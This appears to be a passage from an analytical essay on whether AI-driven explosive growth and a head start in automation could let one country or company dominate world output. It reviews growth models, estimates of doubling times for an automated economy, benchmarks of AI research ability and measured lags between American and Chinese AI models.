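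The reply also doesn't explain why many economists expect modest growth even from far more capable AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts and experienced forecasters to predict American growth under three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, which is close to AGI, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in days or months, and costs no more than a human worker. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 in this scenario, compared with 2.5% in the overall forecast.

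One extra percentage point of growth a year would do little to reorder world output, as the arithmetic in the first section showed. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calculates that rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast. The economists were much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario, giving an 80% chance that it would be between 1% and 7%. Even growing at 7% a year, with 3% growth elsewhere, the United States would need about 29 years to reach half of world output.

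Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth more because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they differed on how fast AI would improve. The dispute may therefore continue even if AI improves. The economists mentioned several limits on growth, including slow adoption, ageing populations and the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

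That last reason is weaker than the others. No developed economy has ever been able to turn its output into workers, but in the rapid scenario one could. Delays in building things are a more serious objection, because they would slow growth even if machines did all the work. But if a power plant takes five years to build, the expansion is delayed, which isn't evidence that growth will settle at 3.5%. The economists gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance of arriving by 2030, and the survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI.

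## Whether automation would make one country's growth accelerate

Most growth models predict that an economy would grow much faster if machines could do all human work. Davidson's argument holds only if the growth rate would also keep rising as the economy expanded, and would depend on the size of the leader's own economy rather than the world's.

### Why machines that replace workers speed up growth

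*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens when machines can fully replace workers in production. The growth rate then depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year and how much of its output the country reinvests. If each machine could build half a machine a year and the country reinvested 40% of output, the stock of machines would grow by 20% a year, ignoring wear. A country with twice as many machines would grow at the same 20%.

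Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate how fast this growth could be if technology did not improve. They calculate that enough computing to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does. A country that saved 20% of its income could then grow by 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which is at the high end of the estimates, their formula gives only 6%. Neither figure includes the cost of robots.

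Growth in this calculation is proportional to the saving rate. A country that saved 40% of its income, as some East Asian countries have, would grow by 60% a year whatever its size.

Robin Hanson's 2001 model, one of the first economic models of machine intelligence, gives a similar jump in growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, at first expensive machines do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, but eventually they do most jobs. Growth rises from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve in the model. Again, nothing in the model makes a large country grow faster than a small one.

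Growth accelerates if the machines improve. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. But countries with the same robot designs would accelerate together.

### When research speeds itself up

For a larger country to accelerate away from a smaller one, it has to improve its own technology faster. The main obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Growth economists often write the growth rate of technology as

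g = c × R^λ / A^β,

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times technology eventually doubles when research effort doubles. The best-known estimate for the American economy is about one-third, so research effort has to rise eightfold for technology to double. The number of human researchers can't keep rising eightfold, but the number of automated ones could if growing output paid for them.

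Suppose machines do a share α of production and a share f of research. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output buys more machines, and the machines do more research. Growth accelerates if

f × r + α > 1.

Trammell and Korinek and Erdil and Besiroglu both derive versions of this condition. With r at one-third, it gives the following results.

| Production done by machines (α) | Research done by machines (f) | f × r + α | Does growth accelerate? |
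|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (roughly today) | none | 0.33 | no |
| 1/3 | all | 0.67 | no |
| 95% | none | 0.95 | no |
| 95% | all | 1.28 | yes |

Once machines do 95% of production, leaving 5% of income for land and other natural resources, they need to do only a little over 15% of research for growth to accelerate. Automating research alone would have a much smaller long-run effect. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would raise technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They add that automated researchers might soon work out how to automate production too, which would make growth accelerate.

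### Fields of research that help one another

The estimate of one-third is an average for the whole economy, and returns to research have been far higher in some fields. In semiconductors, r may have been about 5. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software researchers run more AI, and better software helps to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

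A simplified version with two sectors, software and chips, shows how the feedback adds up. The amount of research AI can do depends on the quality of its software, the quality of its chips and the number of chips. Suppose this amount rises by 1%. Software then eventually improves by fₛrₛ%, where fₛ is the share of software research that AI does and rₛ is the return to that research. Chips improve by f꜀r꜀%. If AI also does a share θ of production, output rises by about θ%, which pays for θ% more chips. Growth accelerates if the three effects add up to more than the original 1%:

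fₛrₛ + f꜀r꜀ + θ > 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, roughly estimate the returns, r, at around 1 for software, with a reasonable range of 0.5 to 2, and at about 4 for chip technology, or somewhat less if chips are approaching physical limits. If the true value for software is 0.8, the feedback would be too weak to keep progress accelerating even if AI did all software research. But if AI also did 5% of chip research and 5% of production, these would add 0.20 and 0.05, bringing the total to 1.05, which is above the threshold of 1.

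Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. It assumes that AI does all software research and that the other sectors are 5% automated. Their equations reach a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. The result is striking because 5% is so modest, but full automation of software research is a much stronger assumption.

### What could stop the acceleration

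Essential tasks that only people can do would limit output no matter how good the machines became. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate this limit by assuming that AI is unlimited on the automated tasks and that all workers move to the remaining ones. At an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, within the range they consider plausible, automating 90% of tasks raises output 100-fold. By the same formula, automating 95% raises it 400-fold and automating 99% raises it 10,000-fold.

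A few tasks that are hard to automate would eventually end the acceleration, but possibly not before one country had outgrown the rest. If a leader with 25% of world output grew 100-fold while the rest of the world didn't grow, its share would rise to 97%. But growth that large would require extremely abundant AI. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI only multiplied the work done on each automated task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold.

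Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. That condition could be hard to meet. In a model that Trammell and Korinek review, output grows only exponentially if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth accelerates only if they take over a rising fraction each year, or eventually all of them.

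Natural resources look like a weaker obstacle, at least at first. According to Trammell and Korinek, they account for less than 5% of income, and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. In their model, if resources received 5% of income and technology improved by a steady 1% a year, fully automating production would still raise growth from about 1.5% to 20% a year. Growth would then stay at 20% unless machines also did enough of the research to accelerate it further. A single country would run short of land and minerals sooner than the world as a whole, unless it could buy them abroad.

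The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could keep accelerating its own progress. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits the gains from speeding up the others, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear improvements, for example in chess.

The growth equations already include the first of these problems, so the question is how large β is. The chess example depends on the choice of scale. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in the odds of beating a given player.

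Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer. If each experiment has to wait for the results of the last, there may be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up discovery. Trammell and Korinek treat this as one of the main reasons automating research might not cause explosive growth. Such a limit would also weaken the advantage of size, because a country with twice as many automated researchers would make discoveries hardly any faster.

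Ord studies a similar limit in AI that improves AI. Each round of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. Designing and training a better model might take months, for example. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

Suppose the first generation takes two years and each one doubles the speed of research, halving the time the next one takes. The equations give infinite speed after four years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the speed of research reaches 32 times its starting level after about 46 months and then doubles every month. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, since some improvements, such as a successor to today's most advanced lithography, could take decades to design.

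A minimum generation time would make growth settle at a very fast but constant rate. If that minimum were the same in every country, the relative gap would stop widening once followers reached that rate, as in Shulman's example.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, which they define as at least 30% a year, and find none decisive. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They warn against much confidence in that estimate because it relies on growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The estimate is for the whole world, so it could be right even if every country grew at the same rate.

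### Why large countries haven't grown faster

The growth models above describe a single closed economy. That makes sense for the world, but applying them to one country requires Davidson's assumption that countries don't learn from one another. If each country's growth were proportional to its own output, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would grow eight times as fast. With American growth at 2.3%, British growth would be only 0.3%.

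Modern growth doesn't follow this pattern. In *Size Really Doesn't Matter* (2006), the economist Andrew Rose compared around 200 countries over 40 years and found that large countries were not systematically richer than small ones, as they would be if size had long been raising their growth rates. More research hasn't made growth accelerate either. Trammell and Korinek note that technology in the leading economies has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century, although the number of researchers has risen enormously.

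Size seems to have mattered when societies were isolated. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) compares regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa was first, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This fits the idea that more people have more ideas, but the sample is small, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

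The best explanation for the difference is that ideas now cross borders. A small country can use research done elsewhere, so its growth depends mostly on world research. Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum estimated in *Trade in Ideas* (1996) that the rich countries they studied, apart from the United States, got most of their productivity growth from ideas developed abroad. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home with export and emigration bans, but this failed so plainly that it had given up the bans by the 1840s, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount.

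In a simple calculation, a little sharing of research removes most of the advantage of size. Suppose one country does 25% of the world's research and another does 5%, and each country's growth is proportional to its own research plus the share of foreign research it can use.

| Fraction of foreign research each country can use | Larger country's growth rate relative to the smaller country's |
|---|---|
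| All | 1.0 times |
| Half | 1.2 times |
| A tenth | 2.2 times |
| None | 5 times |

Even if half of all research stayed secret, the larger country would grow only about 20% faster in relative terms. That would hardly matter at today's growth rates. But if the smaller country were growing by 30% a year, the larger one would grow by about 36%, and a gap of six percentage points would add up within a few decades.

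One-sided secrecy would help the leader more. If a country with 25% of world research used everything published abroad and revealed nothing itself, it would grow a third faster than other countries that shared everything among themselves. Its advantage would increase as its share rose. So the leader might not need to isolate itself, at least while other countries kept publishing.

### Which feedback a country could keep to itself

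A country can outgrow others through accelerating technology only if at least part of the feedback stays within its borders. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide the feedback in AI development into three loops and estimate how likely each would be to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI had automated the work. The last column shows where the work in each loop takes place today.

| Feedback loop | Chance of acceleration | Where the work happens |
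|---|---|---|
| Better AI software | about 50% | a few companies, mainly American and Chinese |
| Better chip technology | about 65% | several countries, including the US, Taiwan and the Netherlands |
| More chip factories, built by robots | about 80% | wherever the factories, equipment and materials are |

They put the chance at about 75% for the first two together and 90% for all three. These are rough guesses about the technology and leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

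The software loop is the easiest for a country to keep to itself, because a single company can run it in its own data centres without publishing anything. But it is also the least likely to keep accelerating. The two hardware loops are stronger, but a leader could keep them at home only by building a complete chip industry or forming a bloc with the countries that have the parts of that industry it lacks.

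A country's size also affects the loops differently. The software loop depends on how much computing power the leading companies have, which need not match the country's share of world output. A large country gains an advantage from robot-built factories only if building more of them also improves the technology.

In the economic loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, higher output pays for more research, so the loop depends more directly on national income. A government could tax its growing economy to fund research, and a rival couldn't copy that funding. But the country would still have to keep the results secret, or its taxes would also fund faster growth in other countries.

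Experience might be harder to copy than research results. Trammell and Korinek suggest that future progress could depend on information from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job. A large economy would produce more of this information, and its companies might keep much of it private. However, an AI company with customers around the world could also learn from foreign factories.

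### How much AI research AI can already do

The software loop needs AI to do nearly all of the research, and evidence from 2026 shows that it can do some parts very well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate coding agent ran the experiments each model designed, so the test didn't depend on how well the model could program. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

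Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the strongest model. On average, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so it would need about 17 hours on one chip to match a result that took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

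But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. So the models are reaching expert results much sooner, but they aren't getting correspondingly further beyond them. Research can keep speeding itself up only if AI keeps finding improvements after the easy ones are gone, so the slower trend in final results may be the better guide to whether it will.

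Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, which raised its estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would lead to a singularity from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive substitution because it assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks represent real AI research. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, unlike much important research.

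AI did much worse when it had to invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as good as one people had recently developed, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen that technique. Their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a single comparison, and AI companies have released stronger models since, but inventing a method is much closer to what the growth models assume.

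AI agents also still struggle to choose which ideas to pursue. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 of their research proposals with the work that human researchers later published. The agents matched the human ideas only 18% as well as the human benchmark. The test may underrate them, because a good idea that nobody else pursued would count as a failure. But even with up to 17 times as many agents, the results stayed well below the human level. If that remained true, a country couldn't make up for poor research judgement just by buying more chips.

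The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the conclusion in its title from two case studies, and argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. There is still no good estimate of f, the share of AI research that AI can do. As a first step, the research organisation Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI development and rated how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

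Even rapid progress on these tests might not favour one country, since researchers in Paris or Seoul can rent Opus 5.5 too. Automated research would give the leader an advantage mainly if its companies kept some models to themselves, or if it had far more computing power to run the models that other countries also use.

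## How fast an automated economy could double and what a head start is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast the leader's economy is growing. Two years of growth adds 7% to an economy that doubles every 20 years, but quadruples one that doubles every year. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates of how fast a fully automated economy could double. Binder assumes that machines do all the work people do now and that technology otherwise stays the same, so none of the growth comes from AI speeding up research.

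### How fast machines could build more machines

Binder uses input-output tables that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles every five years from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. The latest full set, for 2017, covers about 400 industries. One entry might give the value of the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to forecast US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

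The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand if it reinvested everything. With only one industry, the calculation is short. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of equipment and requires b dollars of machines and buildings. The remaining 1 − a − d can all go into new machines and buildings, so the economy grows at the rate

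g = (1 − a − d) / b.

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.6, for example, the growth rate is 0.67 and output doubles in just over a year. With 400 industries, the three numbers become matrices A, D and B, and output becomes a list x of what each industry makes:

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix. Only one mix of industries solves this equation with every industry producing something, and that mix grows at the maximum rate. It looks very different from the American economy. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that sets out the full calculation, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to almost 20%.

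An automated economy could grow much faster because it could reinvest much more of its output. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The table shows how many months output would take to double as Binder adds one obstacle after another.

| Obstacles included | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night | No downtime at all |
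|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and chips | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The middle column allows for maintenance and cooling, and Binder expects robot factories to fall between it and the last column. In a shorter essay, Binder sums up the results as a doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays, and gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. The 20-month figure seems to leave out the delays, because it is about twice the 10 or 11 months near the top of the middle column.

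The machines that replace workers are a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, and that one server full of AI chips can do the thinking for more than a hundred people. A robot that worked around the clock in place of people earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The assumption about servers is much less certain, because it relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when plants run day and night. The shorter essay plays down this uncertainty by claiming that the same rise would hardly affect growth.

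Binder thinks the estimates are too low overall, because today's production methods suit expensive human workers. An automated mine would need no offices, payroll staff or driver's cabs. Its owners could buy cheap machines that last a few years instead of thirty, since an economy that doubles every year soon outgrows its old equipment. Cheap robot labour could also bring back older methods that used more workers and fewer machines, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is that the economy would double every four to eight months without any new technology. He is most confident about the savings on offices and other things that only people need, and much less so about how cheaply engineers could build short-lived machines.

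Energy could prevent growth that fast. If a power system takes P years to generate the energy needed to build another one like it, it can't grow faster than 1/P a year. Binder puts P at about 1.6 years for today's solar panels in an all-electric economy. Such an economy couldn't double in less than 13 months, no matter how good its factories were. Doubling in four to eight months would require fossil fuels or better solar panels. Oil would run short after a few doublings, and burning enough coal to replace it would badly damage the climate.

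Binder calculates that better solar panels, thin and designed to last a single year, could generate the energy used to make them in about ten days, even with storage and long power lines included. The power system could then double in ten days to a month. These panels would rely on materials that nobody yet produces at scale. The calculation covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to multiply.

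### The years before the first doubling

An economy that automated tomorrow wouldn't immediately start doubling every year, because its factories would make plenty of consumer goods but too few of the machine tools and metals needed to build more factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out how quickly the United States could change this mix without cutting current consumption. Energy production, which he considers the best single measure of an economy's size, couldn't double in the first two years even if all the extra output went into investment. It would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again.

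The first effect might be higher prices for physical goods, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. This demand might even lead factories to hire more people for a while. The number of robots would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The speed of the transition depends surprisingly little on how much people invest at the start. In a simple version of Binder's model, total output doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP goes into automated industry every year, and in about twelve if only 0.1% does. An investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated industry reinvests everything it makes. But that delay could be longer than the leader's entire head start.

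### From AI instructions to self-copying machines

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), describe three stages of growth.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | people following instructions from AI | one-time gain of about tenfold |
| Autonomous robot factories | robots and other machines | doubling about once a year at first |
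| Nanotechnology | machines built on a tiny scale | doubling in days or weeks |

The first stage could come early because it requires no new robots. AI would use cameras and microphones to watch people work, advise them in real time and reorganise their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplied together, these estimates give a twelvefold rise in output, which they round to ten. They are unsure of all three numbers, and the last is especially optimistic because former office workers would have to be about as useful in a factory as the people already there.

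Davidson and Hadshar estimate the yearly doubling in the second stage in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which produces value each year equal to about half the value of its machines and buildings, so it would take about two years to replace them all. Better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less. The second starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. They raise this to between one and two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, and building them quickly costs more. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

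These results agree with Binder's, but they aren't independent evidence, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Davidson and Hadshar also give a slower estimate in their note, that the first robot doublings would probably take a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

The evidence for the third stage comes from how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But animals don't have to make steel or computer chips, so this is weak evidence about how fast an industrial economy could double.

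### Reasons to expect slower growth

It may be harder to expand production of chips than of most machinery. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff* suggested that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long waits for chips by investing more in them. But he hadn't studied the question in detail, and he acknowledged that his broad industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

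An engineer at a Samsung chip factory is far more pessimistic in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, estimating that AGI would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to only 17% or 18% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. Chip factories are already so automated that robots would have little left to take over. A lithography machine takes seven to nine months to assemble and install, and a silicon wafer can spend months going through thousands of steps. Engineers then have to study the defects, adjust the process and run more wafers. For the most advanced chips, this has taken one to two years. At 18% a year, production would take more than four years to double.

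The engineer calls this forecast a guess based on personal experience. Most of these delays lengthen the time a factory takes to start working, but a country could still build many factories at once. In Binder's model, the economy can still double every 18 months with average delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment. For growth to stay as slow as the engineer expects, something would also have to limit how many factories could open at once. The few suppliers of lithography parts might do that for the first several years, when a head start would matter most.

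Jobs that machines can't do could also limit growth. Binder replies that people could move into these jobs from all the others, so if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining jobs and are willing to take them. They would probably fill routine factory jobs much faster than jobs repairing lithography machines.

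Even if yearly doubling is possible, it might never happen. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analysis shows "very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees, writing in the series that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never happens. The input-output tables record how industries operate today, so they can't show whether a government would allow a new power station, or whether the station's owners would spend the profits on building another.

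Binder doubts that regulation could stop the growth for long. If one American state banned the robots, investors would move to the next, and if the United States banned them, China would pull ahead. In a July 2026 podcast, Forethought and Binder discuss why this competition makes restraint hard to sustain. This is a convincing reason to expect growth to continue somewhere in the world, but a much weaker reason to expect a particular leader to stay ahead. If other countries can import or develop the same technology, the leader's head start might be short. The leader could also lose its head start waiting for permits. If approvals took two years longer there than in a rival country, a two-year lead in AGI would give it no lead in factories.

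Another LessWrong reader asked who would want all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that countries could spend without limit on arms races or on projects to remake the world. Ordinary demand could also absorb more than that reader assumed. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's current physical output, or over three doublings.

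Consumption would slow growth, because whatever people consume can't be used to build more factories. In the standard model of saving that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses, people reinvest roughly 1/η of output, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they consume more. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2, so people would reinvest at least half of what they produced. That is far more than Americans reinvest today, and the estimates of η come from economies where investment earns much lower returns than it would in an automated economy.

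### What a head start buys

Shulman's 4,096-fold gap, from a one-year lead with monthly doubling, is one case of a general formula. If the leader automates L years before the follower, and each economy then doubles every T years, the leader doubles L/T times before the follower starts. The head start therefore multiplies the leader's size relative to the follower by

2^(L/T)

and no more.

In Binder's example, a country whose economy doubles every year has a two-year head start, so it produces four times as much as a rival that started at the same size. A country with 25% of world output starts at one-third the size of everyone else combined. A fourfold gain makes it four-thirds their size, or 57% of world output. The next table gives the leader's final share for other head starts and doubling times, treating the rest of the world as the follower.

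| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 32% | 40% | 96% |
| 1 year | 32% | 40% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 2 years | 40% | 57% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 5 years | 65% | 91% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

To reach 99% of world output, the same country would have to grow 297-fold relative to the rest of the world, or about 8.2 doublings. Its head start would have to last more than eight years at yearly doubling, or about eight months at monthly doubling. By then, it would produce about 74 times as much as the whole world does now. That is several times what Binder thinks would make everyone as well off as a wealthy American, so the question of who would want so much output is harder to answer for one country than for the world. Reaching 90% is much easier because it requires only about seven times today's world output.

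A small country would need a longer head start. If it started with 0.5% of world output, its economy would have to double almost 11 times to reach 90%, which would take nearly 11 years if it doubled every year. In a comment on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a lead of months might be enough, but that would require machines that double about once a month.

The formula overstates the leader's advantage during the transition, when growth is slower. On Binder's estimates, six years after automating, the leader would have four times its original energy output, and a follower two years behind would have twice its own. The head start would have doubled the leader's relative size instead of quadrupling it, raising a share of 25% to only 40%. The fourfold advantage would come later, once both economies were doubling every year.

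If AI-directed labour gave the leader a one-time tenfold gain in output before anyone else, its share of world output would jump from 25% to 77%. The share would fall back to 25% when the rest of the world got the same gain, unless the leader had used the time to start the next stage early.

### When the gap would keep growing

If doublings get faster over time, the same head start becomes worth more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They base this on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries as production increased. Across the whole economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production.

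Suppose a leader with 25% of world output follows that average pattern, and the rest of the world follows it a year later. The leader's output doubles three times at one doubling a year, then three times at two a year, then three times at four a year, and so on.

| Years since the leader automated | Leader's growth so far | Growth in the rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 40% |
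| 4.5 | 64-fold | 16-fold | 57% |
| 5.25 | 512-fold | 45-fold | 79% |
| 5.6 | 4,096-fold | 91-fold | 94% |

Without acceleration, the leader's share would have stayed at 40%. Even with acceleration, the leader has to grow more than a thousandfold before its share passes 90%, and it may reach physical limits first. If growth speeds up once every five doublings, the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, the leader's share would still be only 84% after its economy had grown about 33,000-fold.

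The table also assumes that each side learns only from its own production. If both used the same robot designs, they would speed up together and the gap would stop widening.

A lasting difference in growth rates can matter more than a head start, because its effect grows every year. Binder gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. If the country that reinvests half automates two years earlier, it grows about 2.2-fold before its rival starts, but the rival catches up within two years and then pulls ahead. A government that can force its people to save might therefore overcome a late start, as long as the leader doesn't respond by saving more.

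Industrial structure could also favour the follower. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 rich countries and, leaving out two with unreliable data, gets maximum growth rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He couldn't find reliable figures for China, but in a reply to *AI Industrial Takeoff* he says he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour. If China could grow at 0.64 a year and the United States at 0.54, a two-year American head start would disappear in about 11 years. However, differences this small could easily be errors in the data, and both countries would probably have changed their production methods long before then.

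### Whether a company could do it alone

The same arithmetic applies to Davidson's example of a company that temporarily has a monopoly on the best AI. The company might get its monopoly by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or even sabotaging its rivals. It would then control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, but very few of its factories. Buying enough of them would take too long. Even if the company spent $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, it would need 200 years to buy half of the world's $400 trillion of physical capital.

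The company would instead have to multiply its own capital. Starting with $1 trillion, it would pass $400 trillion after 8.6 doublings, so it would have to double its capital every month to meet Davidson's nine-month deadline. At one doubling a year, its monopoly would have to last almost nine years, and at Binder's four to eight months per doubling, between three and six years. Starting with $10 trillion would cut the number of doublings only from 8.6 to 5.3.

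All of these figures assume that everyone else's capital stays at $400 trillion. Even then, the company's $512 trillion after nine doublings would be only 56% of the combined total, and reaching 99% would take more than 15 doublings.

Davidson's later, more favourable view of the company's chances depends on the company having AI far more advanced than the first AGI. It would still have to invent, build and start using machines that copy themselves about ten times as fast as today's industry could, and the time this took would count against its nine months.

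## How quickly rivals copy AI and the industry built on it

Davidson's company would have had nine months before its rivals caught up. That is about the longest recent estimate of how far Chinese AI could fall behind American AI. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) attributes this upper limit to export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying. Most measurements from 2026 put the lag at two to eight months. But they compare only AI models, and a rival that matches the leader's models still has to match its chips, power stations and factories.

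### How far behind rival models are

Many of China's best models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models lagged behind proprietary ones on 3 December 2026. The method counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on the same index to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no stronger open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

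The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds longer lags in its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched an American model that was only four months older.

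| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open-weight and closed models (Epoch AI) | from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 and US models (CAISI) | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and US models (Raschka) | November 2026, at release | 64 days |

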